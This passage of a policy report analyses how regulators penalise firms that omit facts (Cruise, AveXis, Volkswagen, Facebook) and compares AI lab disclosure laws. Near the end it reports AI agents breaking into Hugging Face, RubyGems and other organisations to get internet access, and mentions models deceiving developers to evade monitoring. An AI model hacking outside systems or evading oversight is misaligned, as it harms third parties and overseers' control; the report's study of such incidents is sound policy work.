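A company can search its own records much faster than a regulator can. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on 25 October 2023, the day after the California DMV suspended its permits, and received a report three months later. In that time, the lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. They wrote that Cruise had given them unlimited access to its staff and records.

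But the lawyers interviewed no regulators, so their account of what officials saw on 3 October depends mostly on Cruise employees' memories and messages. There were also technical gaps. For example, the lawyers could tell which employees had opened the database that held photographs of the crash scene, but not whether those employees had looked at the ones showing that the car had moved.

Smith's main criticism concerned General Motors (GM), Quinn Emanuel's other client. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. It also credits GM with urging Cruise to mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, but Smith noted that it gives no names, quotations or citations for this. Readers therefore cannot check the claim, which reflects well on one of the law firm's clients. Smith also pointed out that Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash, is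 known for working with defendants.

Cruise dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff while Quinn Emanuel's lawyers were still investigating, and some potential witnesses became unavailable. Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential, which seems too confident given two accounts that Luu describes. In an earlier review by Cruise, one remote operator remembered seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the car's bonnet, and another remembered that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these accounts only after the dismissals in December. One operator then declined an interview and the other did not respond. Their interviews might have helped show how much Cruise's staff understood on the night of the crash.

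The best argument for such reviews comes from the prosecutors who later charged Cruise. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California credited the company with sharing information that the government could not otherwise have obtained. Cruise also made witnesses available and handed over some documents that it could have withheld as legal advice. The prosecutors did not specify which facts were new, and they were explaining why they had agreed to a lenient deal, so this isn't a neutral assessment. But many of the internal messages most damaging to Quinn Emanuel's clients became public through the firm's report.

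The report's cover marks it as privileged and confidential, and the public might not have seen it without pressure from a regulator. On 12 January 2024, a judge at the state utilities commission ordered Cruise to attach the report to a motion to settle the commission's case. Cruise released it a few days before the deadline.

Ranbaxy was less forthcoming. When FDA officials asked in November 2006 for audits by its outside consultant, Parexel, the company said they were confidential. Prosecutors were still seeking them in court in July 2008. The consent decree later required Ranbaxy to hire an outside expert to review its factories and audit its applications, and to withdraw any that contained false data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Outside reviews are more useful to a regulator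 if it settles the scope and its own access before the work begins.

An agency that receives an internal report should use it as a guide to the evidence. It can request the documents cited in the footnotes, the instructions the lawyers received and a list of the people they did not interview. It should also question the most important witnesses itself, before any layoffs.

### Zolgensma and the cost of waiting

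An internal investigation can also delay disclosure. AveXis, a subsidiary of the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, made Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with a severe muscle-wasting disease. To measure the potency of early batches, AveXis had given them to mice bred with a similar disease and recorded how long the mice lived. Staff wrote each death on a card attached to the cage, then copied it onto a data sheet used to calculate the batch's potency.

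On 14 March 2019, while the FDA was reviewing Zolgensma, an AveXis employee alleged that two senior executives had altered some of these data or told others to do so. The allegation mainly concerned the dates on which mice had died. The FDA approved the drug on 24 May, and AveXis told the agency about the allegation five weeks later, on 28 June.

AveXis (2019) defended the delay in a letter to the FDA, saying its investigators had to compare thousands of handwritten and electronic records, which took more than 2,000 hours in the first phase alone. Some discrepancies might be innocent. In a related inquiry, staff had disagreed about whether to count the day of birth when calculating a mouse's lifespan. The company also said it had put off opening a formal quality investigation because the two executives would have seen it and might have interfered. FDA inspectors had found no record of why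 it was postponed, according to RAPS's *Questions Pile Up for Novartis*.

The risk of interference was a good reason not to tell the executives, but AveXis could have told the FDA privately. The risk also became much smaller on 3 May, when the company put both executives on leave. By 8 May, 16 days before the FDA's approval, AveXis had concluded that the allegations were credible enough for a full quality investigation.

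Novartis's chief executive denied that the company had timed its disclosure around the approval, as Mezher (2019) reported in *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma*. But a senior FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency would have missed its target date of 31 May if it had known about the manipulation, though he thought it would eventually have approved the drug anyway. The FDA said in its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* that the manipulated data were a small part of the application and did not change its favourable view of the clinical trials. It also warned of possible civil or criminal penalties.

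In March 2020 the FDA closed the case without regulatory action. Brennan (2020), in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*, worried that other companies might conclude they could safely wait for approval before reporting bad data. AveXis did report the problem itself, and an agency that punishes every company for reporting late may receive fewer reports. Even so, the delay meant that the FDA made its approval decision without knowing about the bad data.

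Novartis has since promised to notify the FDA within five business days after its quality staff receive a credible allegation about data in a pending application (Novartis' *AveXis data integrity* (2019)). If AveXis had followed that rule from 8 May, the FDA would have known by 15 May, nine days before it approved Zolgensma. But the promise is voluntary, and Novartis decides which allegations are credible. A legal duty to correct would work better if the deadline ran from the day the firm received the allegation, with the firm sending a short notice first and its full findings later.

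## Penalising omission

A duty to report quickly changes little if a firm loses nothing by breaking it. Regulators penalise omission so that a firm loses more by leaving something out than by disclosing it. Penalising the omission itself also lets them act without proving that it hurt anyone, which can take years and may be impossible.

The European Commission used such a penalty after Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp. During the merger review in 2014, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), Facebook's staff knew in 2014 that such matching was already possible.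 The misleading answers had not affected the Commission's decision, because it had also assessed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible and found no problem. The approval therefore stood, and the Commission could impose the fine without showing any damage to competition.

NHTSA likewise penalised Cruise for its reports on the October 2023 crash without deciding whether the car was defective. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise left a separate defect investigation open.

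### What the regulator has to prove

Penalties for omission differ mainly in what the regulator must prove about the firm's state of mind.

| Penalty | Example | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for an incomplete answer | US vehicle-safety law | None stated (strict liability) |
| Fine for misleading information | EU merger law, up to 1 per cent of turnover | Intention or negligence |
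| Crime of concealing a material fact | US false-statements law | Knowing and wilful, by a "trick, scheme, or device" |
| Crime of falsifying a record | US obstruction law | Knowing, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence |
| Suspension of a licence | California DMV's order against Cruise | Often none |
| Adverse inference | Assuming that missing data were unfavourable | Depends on who draws it |

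Strict liability is the easiest to apply. The US vehicle-safety law, reproduced by FindLaw, allows a fine of up to $21,000 a day for failing to supply required information, with a maximum of $105 million for a related series of violations. Both amounts rise with inflation. US trucking law, published by GovInfo, sets a far lower cap for failing to keep a record properly, at $1,000 a day and $10,000 in total.

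The vehicle-safety law oddly sets a lower limit on civil fines for anyone who knowingly submits false or misleading information after certifying it as accurate. The limit is $5,000 a day and $1 million in total, so a careless firm can face a civil fine about 100 times larger than a deliberate liar can. The lower limit would make sense for an officer who signs a certificate, but the law applies it to any "person", which normally includes companies.

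Prosecutors can still charge a firm that lies with a crime, but they have more to prove. Cruise's offence falls under the U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011), which requires prosecutors to show that the firm meant to obstruct or influence an official matter. The general false-statements law, reproduced by FSU Law, also covers concealment, but courts have usually required a legal duty to disclose the concealed fact, so a precisely worded information request helps prosecutors too.

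A regulator can often suspend a licence without first establishing intent, as the DMV did with Cruise. An adverse inference, the assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the firm, may not require proof of intent either. An agency deciding on an application can find that the applicant has not made its case. IQWiG did roughly this with reboxetine, though it did not assume that the missing trials had failed. US federal courts are stricter about lost electronic data. A judge must find that the party that lost the data intended to deprive its opponent of them before telling jurors to assume they were unfavourable.

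### When concealment pays

Suppose that disclosing a fault would cost a firm $50 million in repairs and lost sales. Concealing it saves that money but risks a larger loss later. On average, concealment pays when

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit of concealment, *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the firm's total loss if caught. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million, to make concealment a bad bet. If the firm stood to lose only $100 million, its expected loss would be $30 million and it would come out $20 million ahead.

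The total loss includes more than fines. If a firm that is caught still has to pay $50 million for the same repairs, the penalty only has to cover the remaining $117 million.

| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter a $50 million concealment | Largest benefit that a $105 million loss would deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $500 million | $10.5 million |
| 30 per cent | $167 million | $31.5 million |
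| 50 per cent | $100 million | $52.5 million |
| 90 per cent | $56 million | $94.5 million |

NHTSA's maximum penalty of $105 million would not deter this firm at a 30 per cent chance of detection, even with the $50 million in repairs added. But an agency that raised the chance of detection from 10 to 30 per cent, by renting cars to test or checking reports against police files, would cut the loss needed to deter the firm by two-thirds.

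Delay benefits the firm. If the firm can earn 8 per cent a year on its money and expects to pay in five years, the necessary loss rises from $167 million to about $245 million.

The formula also depends on somebody weighing the options. Volkswagen's staff did something like this in 2014, when they considered the possible fines per car. At Cruise, Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent, and if nobody consciously chose to omit anything, the threat of a fine could not have influenced that choice. The threat might still have persuaded the company, months earlier, to have someone check its crash reports against the video.

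### What firms have paid

The next table applies the same 30 per cent chance to real penalties. The percentage is illustrative, and several of the penalties were also for other conduct, such as Volkswagen's cheating itself.

| Firm | Penalties | Largest benefit they would deter |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | $500,000 criminal fine; $1.5 million to NHTSA; $112,500 to California's utilities commission | $0.6 million |
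| Honda | $70 million | $21 million |
| Facebook | €110 million | €33 million |
| GSK, for Avandia data only | $242.6 million | $73 million |
| Ranbaxy | $500 million | $150 million |
| General Motors, ignition switches | $35 million to NHTSA; $900 million forfeiture | $281 million |
| Toyota | $1.2 billion | $360 million |
| Volkswagen | $2.8 billion criminal; $1.5 billion civil | $1.3 billion |

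Cruise's fines totalled $2.1 million, which would hardly have mattered to a company hoping to keep its taxis on the road. Even if detection had been certain, the fines would have deterred Cruise only if concealment was worth less than that to the company.

Daily fines add up slowly when an omission is short. California's $112,500 fine on Cruise was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had offered $75,000. In a January 2024 ruling, a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or another amount under two other sections of state law. The $112,500 that newspapers called the maximum may therefore have been the maximum under only one provision. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

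NHTSA's position was similar. Cruise's one-day report stayed wrong for 31 days and its ten-day report for 23. At $21,000 a day for each report, that comes to $1.13 million before inflation, so the $1.5 million penalty may have been close to the most the agency could get for those two reports.

Cruise lost far more from the suspension of its permits than from fines. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and, as Fortune (2024) reported, recalled all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive resigned, according to TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). Paying the utilities commission's fine did not restore its passenger permit, which NBC Bay Area reported would remain suspended with no reinstatement date. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

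Not all of this was a penalty for omission. Cruise would have had to fix its software even if it had described the dragging on the first morning, and it would still have owed the injured woman compensation, which SFist put at $8 million. The DMV also considered the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended the permits anyway. The deterrent for other firms should be the extra loss Cruise suffered because officials no longer trusted it, which nobody can quantify.

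The NHTSA settlement at least produced information. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. It also had to report every 90 days for two years on its software updates, known traffic violations and, unusually, miles driven in each zip code. But General Motors abandoned the business less than three months after NHTSA signed the order, so the agency probably learned little from the regular reports.

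In 2014, General Motors admitted that it had failed to report a defective ignition switch to NHTSA on time. The defect could cut a car's power and stop the air bags from working, and the recall covered 2.19 million vehicles. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM paid $35 million, about $16 a vehicle. This was the legal maximum at the time, which Congress has since tripled. GM also paid $7,000 a day for not fully answering NHTSA's questions, until it delivered a report by its outside investigator. The report was due by 30 June, so this charge would have reached at most $616,000 if GM met the deadline. Jaeger (2015) reported that GM also forfeited $900 million, about $411 a vehicle, over prosecutors' charges of wire fraud and concealing safety information from NHTSA.

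Volkswagen's penalties were much heavier. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* counts about 590,000 cars, so the $4.3 billion comes to roughly $7,300 a car. Volkswagen had also agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion to deal with the cars on the road and the pollution they had caused. All three sums come to about $20 billion, or $34,000 a car. If cheating was worth, say, $3,000 a car, it made financial sense only if Volkswagen thought its chance of being caught was below about 9 per cent.

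Volkswagen committed a separate crime by destroying documents. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*, one of the company's three felony convictions was for obstruction of justice. The court also put Volkswagen on probation for three years under an independent monitor. A civil settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

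Settlement totals can overstate what a firm paid for an omission. GSK's 2012 settlement was worth $3 billion, but the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* attributes only $242.6 million of that, about 8 per cent, to the crime of failing to report safety data on Avandia (rosiglitazone) to the FDA. GSK paid another $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misled doctors and others about the drug's safety. Most of the rest concerned the promotion of other drugs and false price reports.

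### Fines that regulators don't impose

Detecting omissions deters firms only if the regulator acts on them. The FDA can fine companies and researchers up to $10,000 a day for failing to post required trial results, but RAPS reported in 2026 that the agency had not issued any of these fines in the previous five years.

As of April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. None had led to a civil penalty, Columbia Gorge News reported. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions still listed no penalty for any of the eight notices. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex. If both are formal notices, the total is at least ten.

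Campaigners have asked for much more. FDA (2024) replied to a petition from the group UAEM, which wanted at least 250 preliminary warnings a year and fines for sponsors that ignored formal notices. The FDA had sent fewer than 250 preliminary warnings in total over thirteen years. In spring 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers.

The warnings may work despite the lack of fines. A sponsor has 30 days after a formal notice to correct the problem, and some presumably do. Many late results may also be due to neglect, which a cheap reminder could fix. But a company with an embarrassing result can wait for the notice, post the result within the 30 days and pay no fine for the delay.

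### Credit for owning up

Harsh penalties can discourage a firm from correcting an omission it has already made. If the firm in the earlier example stays silent, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing $167 million, an expected loss of $50 million. If it confesses and receives the full penalty, it loses $167 million for certain. Confessing is cheaper only if it reduces the penalty by more than 70 per cent.

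The US Justice Department adopted its first department-wide policy on self-reporting in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a company that voluntarily reports its own crime, cooperates fully and puts things right will escape prosecution, fines and an outside monitor, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A&O Shearman, another law firm, describes a reduction of 50 to 75 per cent for "near misses", such as a report that comes too late to count as voluntary. In the example, a 50 per cent cut would leave a loss of $83 million, which is still worse than staying silent, while a 75 per cent cut would leave $42 million, which is slightly better. The real incentive to report is weaker than this, because the policy does not reduce what the firm loses to other agencies, lawsuits or falling sales.

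Too much leniency causes the opposite problem, because a firm can conceal a fault, watch the investigation and confess just before the regulator finds it. The discount should therefore shrink the longer the firm waits. In practice, prosecutors have been forgiving. LexBlog describes a government contractor that delayed disclosure and cooperated little at first but still received a reduced fine in 2025.

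Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for cooperating, although it offered to do so only after learning that they had opened an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California noted that the company had pointed out facts likely to interest the government and published its internal findings. Facebook's fine was lower because it admitted the breach and waived its rights to see the Commission's file and have a hearing. Such credit saves investigators time but does little to reveal omissions that officials haven't already noticed.

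There is little evidence on how many firms confess because of these policies. Under an earlier version, the Justice Department announced three decisions in 2023 not to prosecute companies that gave up their profits, the most since 2018, when it announced four (Gibson Dunn, 2024). These figures suggest that the full reward was rare, but they do not show how many companies reported themselves or how many would have done so anyway.

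The 2026 policy also covers only companies. An engineer who helped conceal a fault gains no protection when the employer confesses, and the employer may blame the engineer for it. The people who know most about an omission can therefore have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

### Burying the regulator in documents

Strict liability for incomplete answers gives firms another reason to send everything they have, which is a real cost, especially for a small agency.

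NHTSA penalised Cruise for omitting the most important fact from its narrative, even though the agency already had the full video and Cruise could have argued that it had disclosed everything. The penalty is a useful precedent because, under that approach, a firm can't excuse a misleading summary by pointing to an attachment.

Settlements can also require a firm to organise what it sends. NHTSA made GM provide an index of the remaining complaints and field reports, listing the date of each incident, the car model, and the names of the driver and the complainant.

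Regulators can reduce the burden further by applying strict liability only to items that a firm can list exactly, such as every known crash before a given date. For broad requests, where an honest firm might easily miss something, the EU's negligence test is fairer, and negligence is still much easier to prove than criminal intent. The Commission concluded that Facebook had been "at least negligent", which was enough for a fine.

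### Making individuals pay

Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fines, and the managers who hid the problem may have left by then. This is the best reason to think firms treat fines as a business expense, and larger fines do not fully stop them from doing so.

Prosecutors can charge the managers themselves. In the Volkswagen case, they indicted six executives and employees, but only Oliver Schmidt was in custody when the Justice Department announced the charges. Agents had arrested him while he was visiting Miami, and the other five were believed to be in Germany. A US court later sentenced Schmidt to seven years in prison. Such a sentence probably frightens managers more than any fine on their employer, but proving what one person knew takes a long time.

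GSK's settlement was milder. The company's US president and board had to certify compliance, and the company had to be able to take back bonuses from executives who committed significant misconduct or whose subordinates did. Because the rule covers subordinates, an executive gains nothing by avoiding bad news. But it may give an executive who discovers misconduct a reason to hide it. A regulator could reduce that temptation by letting executives keep the bonus if they report the problem promptly.

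### Evidence on deterrence

Studies of ordinary crime generally find that a higher chance of punishment deters people more than a harsher punishment does. It is less clear how well this applies to companies, which have lawyers to estimate both the chance and the severity.

Settlements over concealment have not always prevented further reporting failures. GSK paid New York $2.5 million in 2004 over claims that it had concealed Paxil trials, but it continued to omit Avandia data from its FDA reports until 2007. GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2015 for concealing information from NHTSA. Eight years later its subsidiary Cruise, which had its own management, gave the same agency a false report. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that deferred prosecution agreements protect companies from the criminal justice system and fail to stop repeat offenders.

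These cases can't show whether penalties deter omission, because they include only firms that penalties failed to deter. A better test would apply the same completeness check to carmakers' reports from before and after Congress tripled NHTSA's maximum fine, to see whether the share of missing incidents fell.

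## What the law lets regulators demand from AI labs

NHTSA could fine Honda and Cruise because Congress had passed a law about reporting safety problems in cars. Similar laws for AI labs are very new. The most important in December 2026 are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Of these, only the AI Act expressly lets an authority question a lab, test its model and fine it for an incomplete answer. Britain has no comparable law, and the US government has relied mainly on agreements with the labs.

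### What the European Commission can ask for

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must draw up technical documentation. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", the company must also assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

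*Article 91* lets the European Commission request this documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to check whether the lab is complying. That phrase is probably broad enough to cover raw data, such as safety test logs, if the Commission can explain why it needs them. Each request has to specify the information, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A lab can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for anything they leave out.

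Article 91 does not oblige a lab to preserve its logs, correct an earlier answer or certify that an answer is complete, all of which a strong request would include. The Commission could still ask for an index of the lab's records or the date of its last search, because both would help it judge compliance.

### Testing the model and fining the lab

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or use independent experts appointed by the Commission. It may do this to assess compliance when the answers to its requests are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API, which other companies' software uses to send instructions to a model, or by other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

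Draft procedural rules would also cover the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the computers that run it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Access to those computers could be very important because they may hold raw data.

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a lab that intentionally or negligently gives an incomplete answer or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the lab's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to labs with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the lab its preliminary findings and hear the lab's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

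Article 101 of the EU AI Act is tougher than the merger law that the Commission used against Facebook, under which the fine was limited to 1 per cent of turnover. Under merger law, an incomplete answer to a "simple" request, meaning one not backed by a formal decision, is punishable only if it is also incorrect or misleading. Article 101 does not distinguish between simple requests and those backed by a decision.

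For a lab with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. At the 30 per cent chance of detection used earlier, that fine would deter concealment worth up to €270 million to the lab.

### How the Commission has used these powers

Labs have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are marked in Articles 91, 92 or 101.

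The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September, but Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, so the earlier date is probably more reliable. More than 30 companies received the requests, which covered security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a company that treated them like a simple request in a merger case and left out something awkward would risk a fine.

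In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks of outside organisations by their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, often using other software. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office requested information from the companies because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient.

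These may not have been new requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said they dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, which are also the subjects of the August letters. Either way, the AI Office was right not to settle for what the labs had chosen to send.

The Commission appears to have used only Article 91 so far. On 11 September, a spokesperson warned that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office may lack the staff to use its testing powers widely. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

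It also has channels for information that labs don't provide, including a complaint form and a confidential whistleblower tool.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act is vague about what a lab must write down. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific, and a lab can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act.

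Signatories promise to give the AI Office a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit severe risks, and a report on each new model that poses systemic risk. The model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples help prevent selective disclosure, because a lab that follows the rule can't pick its five best results. But if a model misbehaved in 5 per cent of test runs, five samples would have only a 23 per cent chance of including one of those runs (1 − 0.95^5).

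The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the lab learns of its model's involvement.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

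The lab must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These updates work much like a duty to correct. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this does not require them to save every log.

### Which incidents labs must report in the EU

Labs may not have to report some of the incidents that regulators most want to hear about. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent could break into another company's computers without causing any of these. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches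 as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 to the AI Office, although Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI was required to, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents.

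OpenAI did not formally report an earlier incident. In May 2026 some of its AI systems infiltrated RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The site stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September OpenAI confirmed its systems' involvement and said the systems had only been trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

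A Commission spokesperson then told Euractiv that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about RubyGems but had never filed an incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but says the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. It also matters when OpenAI realised that its systems were responsible.

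It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that the lab has not released. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a lab's duty to reduce systemic risk begins with the main training run and ends when the lab retires the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act regulates products and relies on ideas such as placing a model on the market. If Gori's doubts are justified, a lab might be able to refuse questions about unreleased models, which are the hardest for outsiders to examine.

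### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

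Much of the risk may come from models that labs use internally, so large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a lab can propose another "reasonable" schedule, and a summary can omit the decisive fact, as Cruise's did.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and mostly requires actual harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that later learns more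 about an incident "may" amend its report, so it has no clear duty to correct the report.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A rule like this would have made Thompson's half-truth about his loans easier to punish. SB 53 gives the state no special power to send a lab questions or test a model. The attorney general can use ordinary investigative subpoenas, but first needs a reason to investigate.

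Labs can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike carmakers that claim confidentiality when they submit documents to NHTSA, labs don't automatically have to give the state an unredacted copy.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A lab cannot use a contract to stop them. Large labs must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. An engineer outside safety work who sees a misleading report has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

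Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation for large developers. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $300,000. That is a trivial sum for a leading lab, and it would not deter a concealment worth more than that.

In an early complaint, reported by Fortune in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk but had not applied the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been unclear. The dispute shows a weakness of SB 53, which has the state enforce a document that the lab itself writes.

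OpenAI now has two such documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it meets its legal obligations, while its older *Preparedness Framework* covers the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. An investigator who alleges a breach therefore has to check which document contains the promise.

### New York and the federal government

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators later amended it to follow California's law closely. From January, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that the definition of a reportable incident is essentially the same as California's. New York also allows redactions on much the same grounds as California. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour deadline and starting date.

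A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include missing reports and false statements. The law has no whistleblower protection of its own, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

No US federal law clearly requires labs to report that an agent has broken out of a test. Fischer and Presta also think the main federal hacking law is a poor fit, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or $7.5 million for a single 30-day omission. The same month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to controls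 and audits, but an accord is much harder to enforce than a statute.

### Government testers who need permission

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test leading models, in some cases before release. Labs have largely given them access by agreement, so they are third-party evaluators rather than regulators. A lab that values the relationship may show them more than it would show an authority that could fine it. But a lab can also decline to share a model, limit the testing time or leave out a version, ordinarily without committing an offence.

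A lab that gave the US centre a false answer could still be committing a crime, though a misleading but true answer would be much harder to prosecute.

The British government promised in 2024 to place binding requirements on companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to do so. Lord Holmes proposed a private member's bill that would have created an AI Authority and required companies to let accredited auditors examine their systems, but such bills rarely become law without government support. For now, a lab that misleads the AI Security Institute risks its reputation and its access to officials, but not a fine under any AI law.

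### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must disclose | Is an omission a breach? | Must labs keep raw records? | Can the authority test the model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; more for those with systemic risk | Yes, in reply to a request, if intentional or negligent | No general rule; Code signatories keep incident documentation for five years | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
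| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; more for those with revenue above $500 million | If a required report is missing or a statement is materially misleading | No; only the unredacted text of redacted documents, for five years | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the largest models | Much as in California | No general rule | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
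| UK | Nobody, under AI law | No | No | Only if the lab agrees | None |
| US federal government | Nobody, under a general AI law | No, though lying to an agency can be a crime | No | Largely by agreement | None specific to AI |

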